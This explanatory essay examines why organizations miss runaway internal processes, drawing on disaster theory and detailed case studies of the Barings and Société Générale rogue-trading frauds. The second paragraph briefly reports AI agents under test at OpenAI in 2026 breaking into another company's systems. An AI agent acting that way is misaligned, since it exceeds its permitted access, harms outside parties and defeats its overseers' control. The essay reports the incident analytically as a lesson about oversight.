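# Why organizations miss runaway internal processes, from rogue trading to AI agents

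## How an organization can fail to see what it is doing

A runaway internal process is activity inside an organization that grows in size or harm while those responsible do not know of it or do not act on it. The best-known example is the rogue trader, a bank employee who builds up bets far beyond what the employer permits and hides the losses. The term also covers a sales force that invents customers to meet a target, or a program that keeps placing orders nobody wants. It excludes attacks from outside, because the people, machines and money involved must be the organization's own. Very often the organization also holds the records that would have exposed the process.

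Software that chooses its own steps can now also carry out the process, as happened at OpenAI in mid-2026, when agents under test broke into another company's systems. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, accounts or web access. The software around it can store a transcript, a record of the agent's reasoning, messages and actions in one run, for a person or another program to read later. Monitoring coverage is the share of agent activity that any monitor examines, so a stored transcript counts toward it only if a monitor reads it.

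### Why delay costs so much

Detection lag is the time between the first harmful act and the moment someone able to stop it understands it. The lag continues if a clerk understands the problem but has no authority to stop it, or if a director receives the right report but misreads it.

How much the lag matters depends on how the harm grows. Suppose two processes have each lost $10,000 so far. The first loses another $10,000 every month, so its total loss is $70,000 after six more months and $130,000 after twelve. The second's total loss doubles every month, reaching $640,000 after six months and about $41 million after twelve. Cutting the lag from twelve months to six prevents a little under half of the first process's total loss and more than 98 percent of the second's.

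Six months before discovery, the doubling loss was one sixty-fourth of its final size, or about 1.6 percent. Acting on it then would have been cheap, but a loss that small was also easy to dismiss.

Most theft at work grows far more slowly than this. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud ran for twelve months before detection. Frauds detected within six months had a median cost of $40,000, against $1.115 million for the 5 percent that lasted more than five years. The longer frauds cost about 28 times as much, an increase that monthly doubling would exceed within five months. The comparison is rough because the short and long frauds are different cases and because the survey omits undetected frauds, which also means the true lag is probably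 longer. Frauds by ordinary employees ran for a median of 8 months, and those by owners and executives for 23.

### Attention, incentives and reporting

An attention failure occurs when a signal exists but nobody looks at it or connects it with other signals. For example, a small firm might pay every month for the phone of an employee who left two years ago. The charge appears on each bill, but the bookkeeper pays the total without reading the lines.

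In an incentive failure, the people who could have investigated or acted gained by not doing so. For example, a shop manager earns a bonus on the store's sales. One assistant sells twice as much as anyone else but also has an unusual number of refunds. The manager doesn't ask about the refunds because doing so would mean losing money.

In a reporting failure, someone sees the problem, but the news does not reach a person able to stop it, or loses its meaning on the way. For example, a cleaner finds water under a boiler and tells the caretaker that it looks bad. The caretaker writes "some damp, keeping an eye on it" in the log, which leaves out the cleaner's alarm, so the building manager reads the log and does nothing.

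Real cases combine these failures. A manager with a bonus at stake also reads fewer reports, and staff who have watched a colleague suffer for complaining learn to keep quiet. It still helps to ask which failure came first, because the remedies differ. For example, more data won't help a manager who would rather not know.

### The ordinary controls

The oldest defence against all this is segregation of duties, the rule that whoever takes an action must not also keep or check the record of it. In a bank, one person makes a trade, a second confirms it with the other party, and a third releases the payment. To get a false trade through, a trader then needs an accomplice or an inattentive colleague. Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995, let one trader both make trades and keep the records of them.

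Reconciliation means checking one's own records against those of an independent party, such as a bank or an exchange. A clerk compares the two lists, ticks off the entries that match and looks for an explanation of the rest. If the clerk gets that explanation from the person who made the suspect entry, the benefit of having an independent record is lost. In 7 percent of ACFE's cases, fraudsters had forced or altered a reconciliation.

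A risk limit caps the exposure (roughly, how much the organization could lose if things go badly) that a person or unit may take on. It works only if somebody measures the exposure correctly and exceeding the limit has consequences. Managers facing a breach can cut the exposure, but they can also raise the limit or change how they measure exposure.

Alerts are automatic notices that a figure has crossed a threshold or that a transaction fits a suspicious pattern. A person has to investigate and close each one. When most alerts are false alarms, that person learns to close them quickly. Someone who judges each alert on its own can decide reasonably every time and still miss what forty of them have in common.

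Auditors review activity after it has happened. Internal auditors are employees who examine the organization's controls for its board. External auditors work for an outside firm and mainly examine the published accounts. Both usually check samples at intervals, so they are better at catching slow problems than fast ones.

Large companies arrange these controls in "three lines of defence". In the version that the Institute of Internal Auditors adopted in 2013, as described in CPA Québec's *Corporate Governance*, the lines are operational management, the risk and compliance functions, and internal audit. In a bank, these are the trading desk, the department that watches the desk's risk, and the auditors who check on both. When the institute revised the scheme in 2020, it acknowledged that the risk function is "never fully independent from management", whatever its formal reporting lines. Internal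 audit has stronger protection. It answers to the board, has free access to people and data, and must not vouch for work it was recently responsible for. But the board still learns about the business mainly from reports, and much of the information in them comes from the people under scrutiny.

More than half of the frauds ACFE studied happened because controls were absent or because someone overrode them. Active methods, such as monitoring and account reconciliation, uncovered fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, such as a call from the police or a confession. This is a correlation, and companies that monitor closely may differ from others in many ways. Tips were the most common source of detection, ahead of monitoring and audit, and exposed 43 percent of the frauds. Employees supplied 55 percent of those tips, and outsiders such as customers, suppliers and competitors supplied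 about a third. Whistleblowers who bypassed the formal channels went most often to their direct supervisor, so a great deal depends on how that supervisor responds.

### Turner's incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiry reports to learn why organizations with such controls still miss problems for years. *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (Turner, 1976) compared inquiries into three disasters, and his book *Man-Made Disasters* followed in 1978. In his account, an organization starts with accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and takes precautions based on them. During an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate while people overlook or misread them. Eventually an incident exposes the accumulated problem, the disaster follows at once, and after the rescue people revise their beliefs.

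The retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes four groups of reasons from Turner's 1978 book for why nobody notices a problem during incubation. First, people hold rigid assumptions, attend to a "decoy" problem that hides a larger one, or dismiss complaints because they come from outsiders. Second, information gets lost in a complicated situation. Third, precautions are outdated or forgotten, so violations do not stand out. Fourth, people are reluctant to fear the worst. The fraud survey gives further support to the point about outsiders, who supplied a third of the useful tips.

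Turner also doubted that one person's error could do so much damage alone. The person needs time and access to a large organization's resources, and the organization's hierarchy will amplify a mistake as readily as it carries out an order. He called the result an "anti-task," a large, orderly piece of work that nobody intended.

If Turner is right, the records of each of these cases should contain dated evidence of odd events going back months or years, known to different people who never put them together. A disaster whose first sign appeared the same day would count against his theory. But the American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that inquiries examine only the systems that failed. Many healthy companies may have equally odd events in their records, and if so, such events are poor predictors of disaster, however damning they look afterwards. This objection applies to every case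 history, including those of banks and AI companies.

### Vaughan's normalization of deviance

Turner described events that go unnoticed or misunderstood, but the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied a case in which the people in charge had noticed, measured and recorded the problem. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, because rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint in one of its booster rockets. NASA had been finding damaged O-rings after flights for years. A presidential commission described managers under schedule pressure who went ahead with the launch over their engineers' objections, and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared NASA's launch decisions to Russian roulette.

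Vaughan at first expected to confirm this, but the archive changed her mind while she was working on *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), as she recounts in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). She drew on more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews, and found that several supposed rule violations were correct procedure. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had "waived" a formal launch constraint before each of the remaining flights of 1985. But at NASA a waiver was a signed document recording that an extra review had taken place.

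Vaughan found a sequence that repeated from launch to launch. Engineers found O-ring damage, treated it as a possible danger, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. The shuttle flew and came back, and the decision became a precedent for accepting the same damage, or somewhat more, the next time. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own rules because nothing bad has yet followed. At NASA the departure was in how the seals performed, though the paperwork stayed in order. Engineers and managers together reached an understanding that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong", according to a sentence from the book reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*.

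Drift is a related term for the gradual movement of a system away from its intended behavior, in steps that are each too small to notice. It differs from normalization, which is a change in how people judge the system, and either can occur without the other.

Vaughan uses the term structural secrecy to explain why other people at NASA, who could have stepped in, did not. The signals were mixed because clean flights followed damaged ones, and once damage became frequent it also became routine. At the lowest level of the pre-launch review, engineers argued all day over thick packets of charts. At the top level, the review took ten minutes and covered two pages, and the doubts were no longer included. The word "catastrophe" had also lost its force because it was an official category that applied to more than 700 shuttle parts, so a memo that later read like a desperate warning had looked fairly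 ordinary to the people who received it.

How much to believe Vaughan over the commission depends on whether insiders knew they were gambling. Her best evidence is that the engineers who opposed the final launch had themselves judged the risk acceptable in earlier charts. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that managers simply overruled their staff year after year. It is a weaker excuse for the decision on the night before the launch, when the engineers did object.

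In a bank or a software company, her theory would predict a long record of approved exceptions that grow over time, each citing the one before. The staff would be genuinely surprised by the outcome. Secret accounts or forged confirmations would point to another explanation.

### Ocasio and the limits of attention

Neither account explains which of the thousands of things going on in a company its managers will look at. *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (Ocasio, 1997) builds on the economist Herbert Simon's 1947 argument that people can attend to only a few matters at a time. Ocasio defines attention as decision-makers noticing, encoding and interpreting issues and possible answers, and focusing time and effort on them. What managers do depends on what they attend to, which in turn depends on their situation. The firm's rules, resources and relationships largely determine that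 situation.

The most useful part of Ocasio's theory is about mundane things: the meetings, reports and procedures he calls "channels", which have a place, a length and an agenda. A committee that meets at the factory will tend to think about production problems. If the same people meet at headquarters, they may spend the hour on something else, though they are just as intelligent and diligent. Turner had similarly observed that organizations coordinate by getting decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration".

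Ocasio presents the model as a set of concepts and mechanisms rather than a full theory. Its obvious weakness is that after any failure, one can say that attention was elsewhere. A useful prediction has to start from the channels, by checking which regular report contained the bad number, who received it, and what else was on the agenda that day. The model suggests that the signal will be in a record that no routine brought to anyone with authority, or in a report that reached such a person under a heading that made it someone else's responsibility. It also implies that firing the inattentive manager will change little if the successor has the same calendar.

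None of the three theories centers on deliberate deception. Turner wrote about errors and misread events, Vaughan concluded that Challenger was a mistake, not misconduct, and Ocasio described busy managers. In ACFE's cases, by contrast, only 11 percent of the frauds involved no concealment. A trader who forges a confirmation is trying to keep colleagues from noticing. The theories can help explain why those colleagues accepted the forgery, but they explain much less about why the trader produced it.

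## Barings, 1992 to 1995: a trader who also kept the records

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, went into administration on February 26, 1995. Nick Leeson, who ran its futures office in Singapore, had lost £827 million on unauthorized trades, more than twice the bank's capital. Two official inquiries followed. The Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision published its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) in July. Michael Lim and Nicky Tan, accountants appointed as inspectors by Singapore's finance ministry, reported later that year and criticized the bank's managers more harshly.

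### How account 88888 hid the losses

Leeson traded mainly in futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The most important for this case followed the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese share prices. Buyers of these futures gain when the index rises, and sellers gain when it falls. The exchange takes a cash deposit, called margin, from both sides and demands more when a position loses money.

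Barings allowed Leeson to carry out clients' orders and to do a kind of arbitrage it called "switching". The same Nikkei contract traded in Osaka and on SIMEX, the Singapore exchange, at slightly different prices. Leeson was supposed to buy the cheaper contract, sell an equal amount of the more expensive one and wait for the gap to close. If the index fell, he would lose little because gains on the contracts he had sold would largely offset losses on those he had bought. He had no permission to bet on the direction of the market or to sell options.

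Leeson also ran the settlement staff, who confirmed his trades, paid for them and kept the records. The economists Brown and Steenbeek, in *Doubling*, trace this to the office's opening on July 1, 1992, when managers saw no need to separate trading from settlement because Leeson would only execute orders for other Barings companies. By early 1993 he was also trading with the bank's own money, but he kept both jobs.

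On July 3, 1992, Leeson opened account 88888 as an error account. Traders use error accounts to hold small mistakes until they can correct them, normally the same day. About five days later, he had the office's software changed so that the account no longer appeared in the daily reports to London. It remained only in the file used to calculate margin.

From then on he could move losses into the account by changing the prices of trades after they were made. He used cross-trades, in which one member of the exchange acts for both the buyer and the seller. On January 25, 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 10,047 contracts from the arbitrage account at 18,220 points. The settlement staff then recorded an average price of 18,318. At ¥500 a point, the extra 98 points gave the arbitrage account a false profit of ¥492 million and account 88888 a matching loss. An independent clerk comparing the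 office's books with the exchange's would have found two prices for the same trade, but the clerks in Singapore worked for Leeson, and he signed off the reconciliations himself.

The Board's figures, reproduced in the case study *Not Just One Man*, show how far the reports were from the truth. The amount for 1992 is the cumulative total minus the 1993 loss.

| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Cumulative loss |
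|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | not given | about £2m | about £2m |
| 1993 | £8.8m | £21m | £23m |
| 1994 | £28.5m | £185m | £208m |
| January 1 to February 27, 1995 | £18.6m | £619m | £827m |

The cumulative loss grew ninefold in 1994 and then fourfold in the first eight weeks of 1995, an average of one doubling a month. But according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), at one point in early February Leeson had won back everything he had lost since New Year. Most of the 1995 loss came in the last two weeks, and a quarter of it came on a single day. Closing out his positions cost another £100 million. Barings had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if someone had found the account at the end of December.

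### Who saw what

*Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report* describes Lim and Tan's finding that, from the beginning, the group's securities arm received details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day for three years, including those in account 88888. Leeson had removed the account from the reports that people read, but it still appeared in a file that went unread, so missing it was a simple failure of attention.

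In August 1994 Barings' internal auditors described Leeson's two jobs as "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They asked that he stop supervising the settlement staff, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with SIMEX and with the bank. Simon Jones, the regional operations manager, told them that Leeson would stop "with immediate effect", but Leeson went on doing all of them. The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the settlement office, but senior managers replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager.

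Jones later told a court that the chief executive had ordered him to concentrate on problems at another office, according to The Independent's *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*. That may be true, but it also shifts the blame away from Jones, who had told the auditors that the change would happen, and it doesn't explain why nobody in London checked that it had. The auditors had clearly warned people with the authority to act, and those people accepted a promise that the change would be made.

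The cash transfers were harder to miss. By the end of December 1994, London and Tokyo had sent Singapore a total of $354 million, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months. Leeson had a plausible explanation. Arbitrage needs large volumes to make money, and each exchange requires its own margin even when the two positions cancel out. He also said that SIMEX was demanding deposits during the day, before clients in other time zones could pay, so Barings had to lend them the money.

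If the money had in fact covered clients' positions, the clients should soon have paid it back. By February 24, Barings had recovered only $50 million of the $540 million it had sent. Nobody matched the loans to individual clients. The credit department set no limit on them and apparently didn't know who the borrowers were. The committee that watched market risk worried about the size of the positions but believed they were hedged, with each bet offset by an opposite one. When the Bank for International Settlements, an organization of central banks, asked Barings about its positions on January 27, managers disregarded the query because they also believed the positions were hedged.

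Several people in London noticed that something was wrong. From November 1994 the requests for dollars were usually for a round sum, split evenly between clients and the bank's own trading. Tony Hawes, the group treasurer, thought this "quite too much of a coincidence", and David Hughes in his department said it could not be right. Brenda Granger in settlements recalled joking about sending somebody's mother out to help because Leeson was so busy. In February 1995 Tony Railton, a settlements clerk, discovered that the Singapore staff started with the total they needed and made up the individual figures to fit it.

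Hawes had taken the false figures for sloppy bookkeeping. He went to Singapore twice in February, but by then the losses were growing faster than he could investigate them. An earlier chance to find the problem had come around the end of November, when Leeson's superiors in the derivatives business grew uneasy about Singapore's accounts and asked for a report. The report satisfied them about the funding costs, but Hawes pointed out that somebody still had to reconcile the loans to clients. According to The Independent, managers gave that job to Jones and Leeson.

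At the end of 1994 the Singapore accounts were also short by about £50 million, or $83 million, which was recorded as money supposedly due from the American firm Spear, Leeds & Kellogg. Early in 1995 the auditors at Coopers & Lybrand noticed that the money had not arrived, and they told Jones and London. Barings' staff gave two explanations. In one, Leeson had arranged a private options deal between Spear Leeds and a French bank. In the other, his office had paid the wrong party by mistake. The first would have been unauthorized trading and the second an $83 million blunder, so either warranted an investigation. There is no record that managers took steps to prevent another unauthorized deal.

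Accounts differ on how the news was passed up the hierarchy. Ron Baker, the head of the financial products group and Leeson's ultimate boss, told a parliamentary committee that colleagues had hidden the matter from him and fraudulently used his name to get the auditors' approval, according to South China Morning Post's *Accusation of cover-up at Barings*. The Singapore inspectors also alleged that senior managers had concealed or played down the discrepancy. But the Singapore authorities later decided that neither Jones nor James Bax, the regional manager, had charges to answer, according to South China Morning Post's *Bax escapes Barings prosecution*.

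In a letter of January 11, 1995, the exchange, SIMEX, complained of a shortfall of about $116 million in the margin for account 88888, which its system listed as a customer account. The account's initial margin was more than $342 million. SIMEX also suspected Barings of breaking its rules by financing the customer, and it objected that the office could not explain the problem when Leeson was away. Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and nobody sent a copy to the operational heads in London. This reporting failure came when about three quarters of the final loss was still ahead.

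Lim and Tan accepted that SIMEX was not responsible for managing its members' affairs, but they concluded that it could have picked up signs of irregularities, according to *Simex Audit Division Came Close To Collaring Leeson, Says Report*.

After the collapse, nobody at Barings would say they had been in charge of Leeson. The bank used a "matrix", in which overseas staff answered to a local manager for administration and to a head of product for their business. Bax and Jones, the local managers, said they were not responsible for his operations. Mary Walz, who ran equity derivatives under Baker, thought that Fernando Gueler in Tokyo supervised the daily trading. Gueler said Baker had told him in October 1994 that Leeson would report to London, which he took to mean Walz. She disputed this. By then they all had a reason to deny responsibility, so their testimony is weak evidence of what they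 had believed in 1994. But telephone tapes show that Leeson spoke often to both Walz and Gueler, and each of his superiors could have assumed that another was checking the details.

### Why the results looked calm

Leeson's way of recovering losses resembled an old betting system in which a gambler doubles the stake after each loss and stops at the first win. If the gambler starts by betting one unit on a fair coin, the first win makes up for all the earlier losses and leaves a profit of one unit. A gambler with enough money for ten bets has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units, and loses it all only if ten tosses in a row go wrong. Each cycle therefore wins 1 unit with probability 1023/1024 and loses 1,023 units with probability 1/1024, so the average gain is zero.

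An employer who is shown only the finished cycles sees a long run of small wins. The chance of a hundred successful cycles in a row is about 91 percent, and ruin becomes more likely than not only after about 710 cycles. But a gambler who has lost nine times in a cycle is down 511 units and about to stake another 512. If the tenth toss wins, the employer sees the same result as after a win on the first. Each extra loss roughly doubles the debt, so the danger grows fastest when the gambler has the strongest reason to hide it.

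Account 88888 let Leeson hide his unfinished doubling cycles. In a passage from his memoir that Brown and Steenbeek quote, he describes turning a £6 million loss back into a profit in July 1993 by doubling his bets. He was relieved, but the following Monday he used the account again. Until October 1993 he always recovered his losses. The steady profits he reported to London also depended on the altered prices, so they would have looked healthy even in months when the doubling failed.

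Leeson added a similar gamble by selling options in pairs. Each pair paid him a fee immediately and made a profit if the Nikkei stayed near its current level, but exposed him to very large losses if the index moved far. He sold more than 37,000 pairs over fourteen months, and the fees helped pay his margin. On January 17, 1995, an earthquake struck Kobe. Three days later he bought 10,814 Nikkei contracts, and on the next trading day the index dropped about 1,000 points. His holding of March contracts grew from 27,158 on January 27 to 55,206 on February 22.

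Brown and Steenbeek tested the doubling explanation against the exchanges' price and volume data and the records of Leeson's last weeks. They found that he added heavily to his position when prices fell and sold some of it when they rose. This only loosely resembles the coin game, because a falling market may not recover and Leeson didn't follow a fixed schedule of stakes. His position was also harder to abandon than a bet on a coin, because by the end he held 49 percent of the outstanding March contracts and selling them would have pushed the price down further.

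The Singapore inspectors estimated that stopping Leeson at the end of January would have limited the loss to about a quarter of its eventual size. Barings could probably have absorbed that loss and stayed independent.

### A formal model of the temptation

Doubling explains how a hidden loss grows, but not why a sensible trader would begin a gamble whose average gain is zero. *Rogue traders* (Dong, Guasoni and Mayerhofer, 2023) answers this with a mathematical model in which nobody is desperate or confused.

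Two traders each invest a share of a firm's capital in an honest business that makes money on average. Each receives a fixed fraction of their own results, including losses. A trader can cheat by secretly betting all of the firm's capital. With a small probability ε, the bet bankrupts the firm and both traders lose everything. Otherwise it earns a return of 1/(1 − ε) − 1 on the firm's capital, which the cheat passes off as skill. The bet is fair, so the firm gains nothing from it on average. The ten-toss game is one example, with ε equal to 1/1024 and a gain of 1 unit on a capital of 1,023.

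Suppose one trader manages a tenth of a firm's capital and another manages the rest. The first cheats by making a bet with a 1 percent chance of ruining the firm. If the bet succeeds, the firm earns about 1 percent, all of it in the cheat's portfolio, which grows by about 10 percent. Allowing for the chance of ruin, that portfolio is worth 9 percent more on average. The other trader's portfolio is worth 1 percent less, because it shares the risk but not the gain. Since it is nine times as large, the other trader's expected loss equals the cheat's expected gain.

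The model's traders are risk-averse, so one who managed all the capital would never cheat, because there would be no one to shift the risk to. With two traders, each has a "fraud threshold", a share of the capital below which the trader gains by cheating. A trader whose share falls to the threshold cheats just enough to keep it from falling further. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither trader can do better by changing strategy alone.

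In the paper's main example, two identical traders expect to earn 10 percent a year with a volatility (the typical size of the swings) of 20 percent, and they stay for three years on average. The paper's formula gives a threshold of about 43 percent for a trader whose colleague is honest. The threshold is lower if the colleague can cheat too, because the firm is already in more danger. When both can cheat and each starts with half the capital, the firm survives about 95 percent of the time.

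In the model, the fraud adds no volatility, so an observer who continuously watched the traders' wealth could not detect it before the bankruptcy. That result depends on what the observer can see. At Barings, losses in account 88888 forced Leeson to keep asking for cash before the collapse. The model leaves out auditors, reconciliations and margin calls, so we cannot use it to judge whether anyone at Barings should have caught him. It also assumes that the trader calculates coolly, whereas Leeson described his trading as an addiction. The model's useful result is that a trader can be tempted even without a bonus that rewards gains and ignores losses, as long as the trader keeps the gains and colleagues share the ruin.

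### How much was Leeson and how much was Barings

According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, the Board attributed the failure to one person's unauthorized trading. The Independent reported that Eddie George, the governor of the Bank of England, told members of Parliament it was "a premeditated thing". The timing supports this view, since Leeson opened the account two days after the office started trading and hid it within days, well before he had a large loss to conceal. He had also given his staff standing instructions to shred one copy of the account's records and hand him the other, according to investigators' documents that The Independent described.

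Leeson's motive is less clear. George said there was no evidence that Leeson had benefited personally from the dealings, according to The Herald, although Barings had proposed a $720,000 bonus for him for 1994. Leeson later said he had not expected to last more than two days. Treasury Today quotes him as saying that when head office kept sending money, he concluded that if it hadn't noticed in two days, it wouldn't notice in a thousand. This account makes him look less like a careful planner, but he had the most to gain from spreading the blame.

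The other view is that Barings had made a loss of this kind likely. The Board itself described an almost total failure of controls, and the Singapore inspectors wrote of "institutional incompetence", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Barings management blamed for collapse*. In Euromoney, Tony Shale described a long feud between the old merchant bank and its newer securities arm, during which the Asian derivatives business grew too fast for anyone to supervise properly. The draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million after the same amount had been set aside for bonuses. Leeson's supposed arbitrage had at one point provided more than 60 percent of the group's derivatives revenue, so a manager who investigated it might have put their own and their colleagues' pay at risk.

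That could have caused an incentive failure, but there is little evidence that it did. No document or testimony shows that anyone avoided questioning Leeson to protect a bonus. The senior managers seem to have believed the profits were real. Peter Baring, the chairman, found them "pleasantly surprising", and he and his colleagues did not know which contracts produced most of the money. They never properly asked why a low-risk trade was so profitable, or why larger rivals weren't doing the same. Greed would explain this, but so would admiration for a star trader or ignorance of the business.

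The case against the bank's controls is much stronger. Dong and colleagues point out that other traders at Barings could not settle their own trades. Those traders worked for the same bonus-paying bank, but they couldn't have hidden losses as Leeson did. In 2003 a High Court judge found the Singapore office's outside auditors negligent on two counts. He also found "a high level of fault" among Barings' managers, who had kept funding Leeson "without any serious attempt" to find out why he needed the money, according to BCR Publishing's *High Court finds Deloitte & Touche negligent in its audit of Barings*.

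It is hard to say whether letting one person trade and keep the records made the loss likely, because nobody has counted the offices where one person did both jobs and stayed honest. But it certainly made a loss hard to stop. If Barings had given Leeson's four duties to someone else in August 1994, that person would soon have had to sign a reconciliation with SIMEX, and would have had good reason to ask about an account that managers in London had never heard of.

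## Société Générale, 2005 to 2008: alerts closed one at a time

Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, had the segregation of duties that Barings lacked. Even so, in January 2008 it discovered that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had secretly bet €49 billion on rising share prices. The affair cost the bank €4.9 billion.

The fullest account is *Mission Green* (2008), by Société Générale's General Inspection department. The accounting firm PwC (2008) reviewed the controls for the bank's directors but relied on the inspectors' findings about the fraud. Since both worked for the bank, their reports are better evidence of how the controls failed than of what managers knew. The judgment of the Cour d'appel de Paris (2012), which convicted Kerviel on appeal, adds testimony from him and his superiors about what managers knew.

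### How a €49 billion bet looked small

Kerviel joined the bank in 2000 and worked for more than four years in the middle office, which records and checks trades. He became a junior trader in January 2005. His desk sold turbo warrants, which let customers bet on a share or an index and which expire early if the price crosses a set barrier. He was supposed to offset each sale with an opposite position, usually in futures, so the bank risked little whichever way prices moved.

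From January 2007 the desk's eight traders shared a risk limit of €125 million. The bank applied it to their net position, meaning purchases minus sales. If a trader bought €100 million of warrants and sold €90 million of futures, only €10 million counted toward the limit. The bank did not limit the total value of the trades.

A trader could therefore hide a real purchase by entering a fictitious sale. Suppose a trader buys €10 billion of futures and enters a fictitious sale of €9.95 billion. The system reports a net position of €50 million, well within the limit. If the index falls by 1 percent, the real contracts lose €100 million, the fictitious ones show a gain of €99.5 million, and the reported loss is only €0.5 million.

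The trick fails as soon as somebody asks the other party to the trade, the counterparty, to confirm it or pay. Kerviel knew from his old job when that would happen. He gave some trades a start date weeks ahead, because the bank sought confirmation only a few days before that date. He entered others against ClickOptions, a subsidiary whose books the bank compared with its own only once a month. For others he gave the counterparty as "pending", which kept the trade out of the accounts. He then cancelled each trade before the check and entered a new one. The inspectors found 947 of these trades.

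After he closed a real position, he had to hide the resulting gain or loss. On March 1, 2007, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 shares in SolarWorld at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. Both trades were fake, and their combined loss of €22.7 million hid most of a real gain.

The first fictitious trades date from about July 2005, and the hidden positions stayed below roughly €140 million until the end of 2006. In 2007 Kerviel bet on falling prices, with a position that reached €5.6 billion at the end of March and more than €30 billion in July. According to the Paris court, he was down €2.1 billion at the end of June, but then the market fell. A second €30 billion bet in the autumn also made money, and he ended the year with no hidden index position and a secret profit of €1.5 billion.

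Jérôme Kerviel built the €49 billion position between January 2 and January 18, 2008. The bank sold it over three days from January 21 and lost €6.4 billion. Hidden profit from his earlier trades reduced the net loss to €4.9 billion. The bank took about two and a half years to detect his unauthorized trading, but if it had done so at Christmas 2007, it would have had a €1.5 billion gain instead of a loss.

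### The 74 alerts

The inspectors searched for emails in which control staff had flagged an anomaly in Kerviel's trades, and found 74 alerts dated between June 2006 and January 2008. They linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other 10. The table groups the alerts by type of check.

| Check | Alerts | Direct link | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market risk | 25 | 2 | Blamed recurring recording errors and made sure the figure returned to normal |
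| Trade entries and data transfers | 16 | 12 | Accepted Kerviel's answer or correction |
| Traders' results against the accounts | 13 | 12 | Accepted his explanations, even improbable ones |
| Movements in account balances | 7 | 0 | Confirmed that trading data explained the balances |
| Reconciliation with subsidiaries | 5 | 5 | Accepted that he had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Back-office settlement and reconciliation | 4 | 4 | Accepted corrections or explanations without proof |
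| Counterparty risk | 2 | 2 | Passed the alert on to a team that did not try to understand his answer |
| Broker commissions | 1 | 1 | Checked the total against invoices |
| Regulatory capital | 1 | 1 | Kept asking until the fraud came out |

The market risk team received a third of the alerts, but only two of those were directly linked to the fraud, probably because the team measured net exposure, which the fictitious trades kept small. Kerviel raised one alert himself in December 2007, when he asked why his broker commissions were so high.

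### April 2007: a gap of €94 million

At the end of March 2007 Kerviel had an unrealized loss of about €87 million. He covered it with fictitious gains of €88 million on "pending" futures and €6 million on a private contract with ClickOptions. The futures appeared in the trading system but not in the accounts, so the two no longer matched.

Marine Auclair worked on the team that compared them. According to her testimony in the Cour d'appel de Paris judgment, the team began each month with €1 billion to €3 billion in discrepancies and had to reduce them to €8 million. On April 11 a €94 million gap was still open. The next day another team reported that ClickOptions did not recognize its contract.

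Kerviel told them that several warrants had hit their barriers at the end of March, but that nobody would know the amount due on them until April. He said he had entered artificial trades to balance the figures in the meantime. Auclair alerted the finance department, which called an urgent meeting with Kerviel on April 13. The finance staff understood that the trades were fictitious but took them for an odd way of correcting a valuation. They agreed to adjust the accounts if he could prove his story.

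Kerviel supplied a spreadsheet and a description of the warrants in Finnish. The risk department compared the spreadsheet with the trading system, and the two matched. But Kerviel had altered the warrants' descriptions in the system beforehand, so both records came from him. He changed the descriptions back afterwards.

Auclair also emailed two of his superiors. Martial Rouyère, two levels above Kerviel, was in New York and did not follow the matter. His boss, Philippe Baboulin, went to see Kerviel and urged him to send the documents quickly. When the adjustment went through, Baboulin wrote to him, "ok, well played." Both managers could have ordered an investigation, but the matter had reached them as an accounting problem with a deadline.

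Kerviel later told the investigating judge that his story implied the bank had to buy back €5 billion of its own warrants, which was "absolutely not credible". This claim suited his defence, but the people at the meeting could have done the same calculation.

A similar gap appeared in the April accounts, and he explained it with invented data-entry errors and forged emails. He had learned from the questions which check to avoid, so for the May accounts he switched from the pending futures to other fictitious trades.

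### November 2007: the letters from Eurex

Eurex, the German exchange where Kerviel traded index futures, wrote to the bank twice in November 2007 about his activity. The inspectors did not count these letters among the 74 alerts. In one question about his strategy, Eurex mentioned that he had bought 6,000 futures on the DAX, the German share index, in two hours, though it was not asking about the size of his trades. The contracts were worth nearly €1.2 billion. Eric Cordelle, his direct manager, later testified that Kerviel's authorized arbitrage could have required 500 or 600 contracts at most.

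The compliance department dealt with the letters by getting explanations from Kerviel and sending them to Cordelle to verify. Kerviel did not fully answer Eurex's questions, and he contradicted Eurex about the direction of his positions. Eurex was wrong about the direction, which may have made Kerviel's other answers more believable.

Cordelle did not react, and nobody above him knew of the letters. In its second reply, on December 10, the compliance department offered a conference call, but Eurex never accepted. Kerviel had not yet started building the €49 billion position. As at Barings, the bank had let the trader supply the answer to a useful question from an exchange.

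### Why following procedure was not enough

The inspectors found only three cases in which staff had broken a control procedure that could have revealed the fraud. The procedures mostly required them to clear discrepancies, and Kerviel made that easy by offering to correct or cancel the trade. PwC concluded that staff had confused resolving a discrepancy with checking whether the explanation was true.

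The procedures often did not require staff to report even very large anomalies to a superior. PwC also found no systematic way of combining warnings. Kerviel varied his fictitious trades so that he rarely dealt with the same people. A back-office clerk who received an apology for one odd trade had no reason to know that finance had questioned a different one the month before. This was an attention failure, because each department had part of the evidence and nobody was responsible for putting it together.

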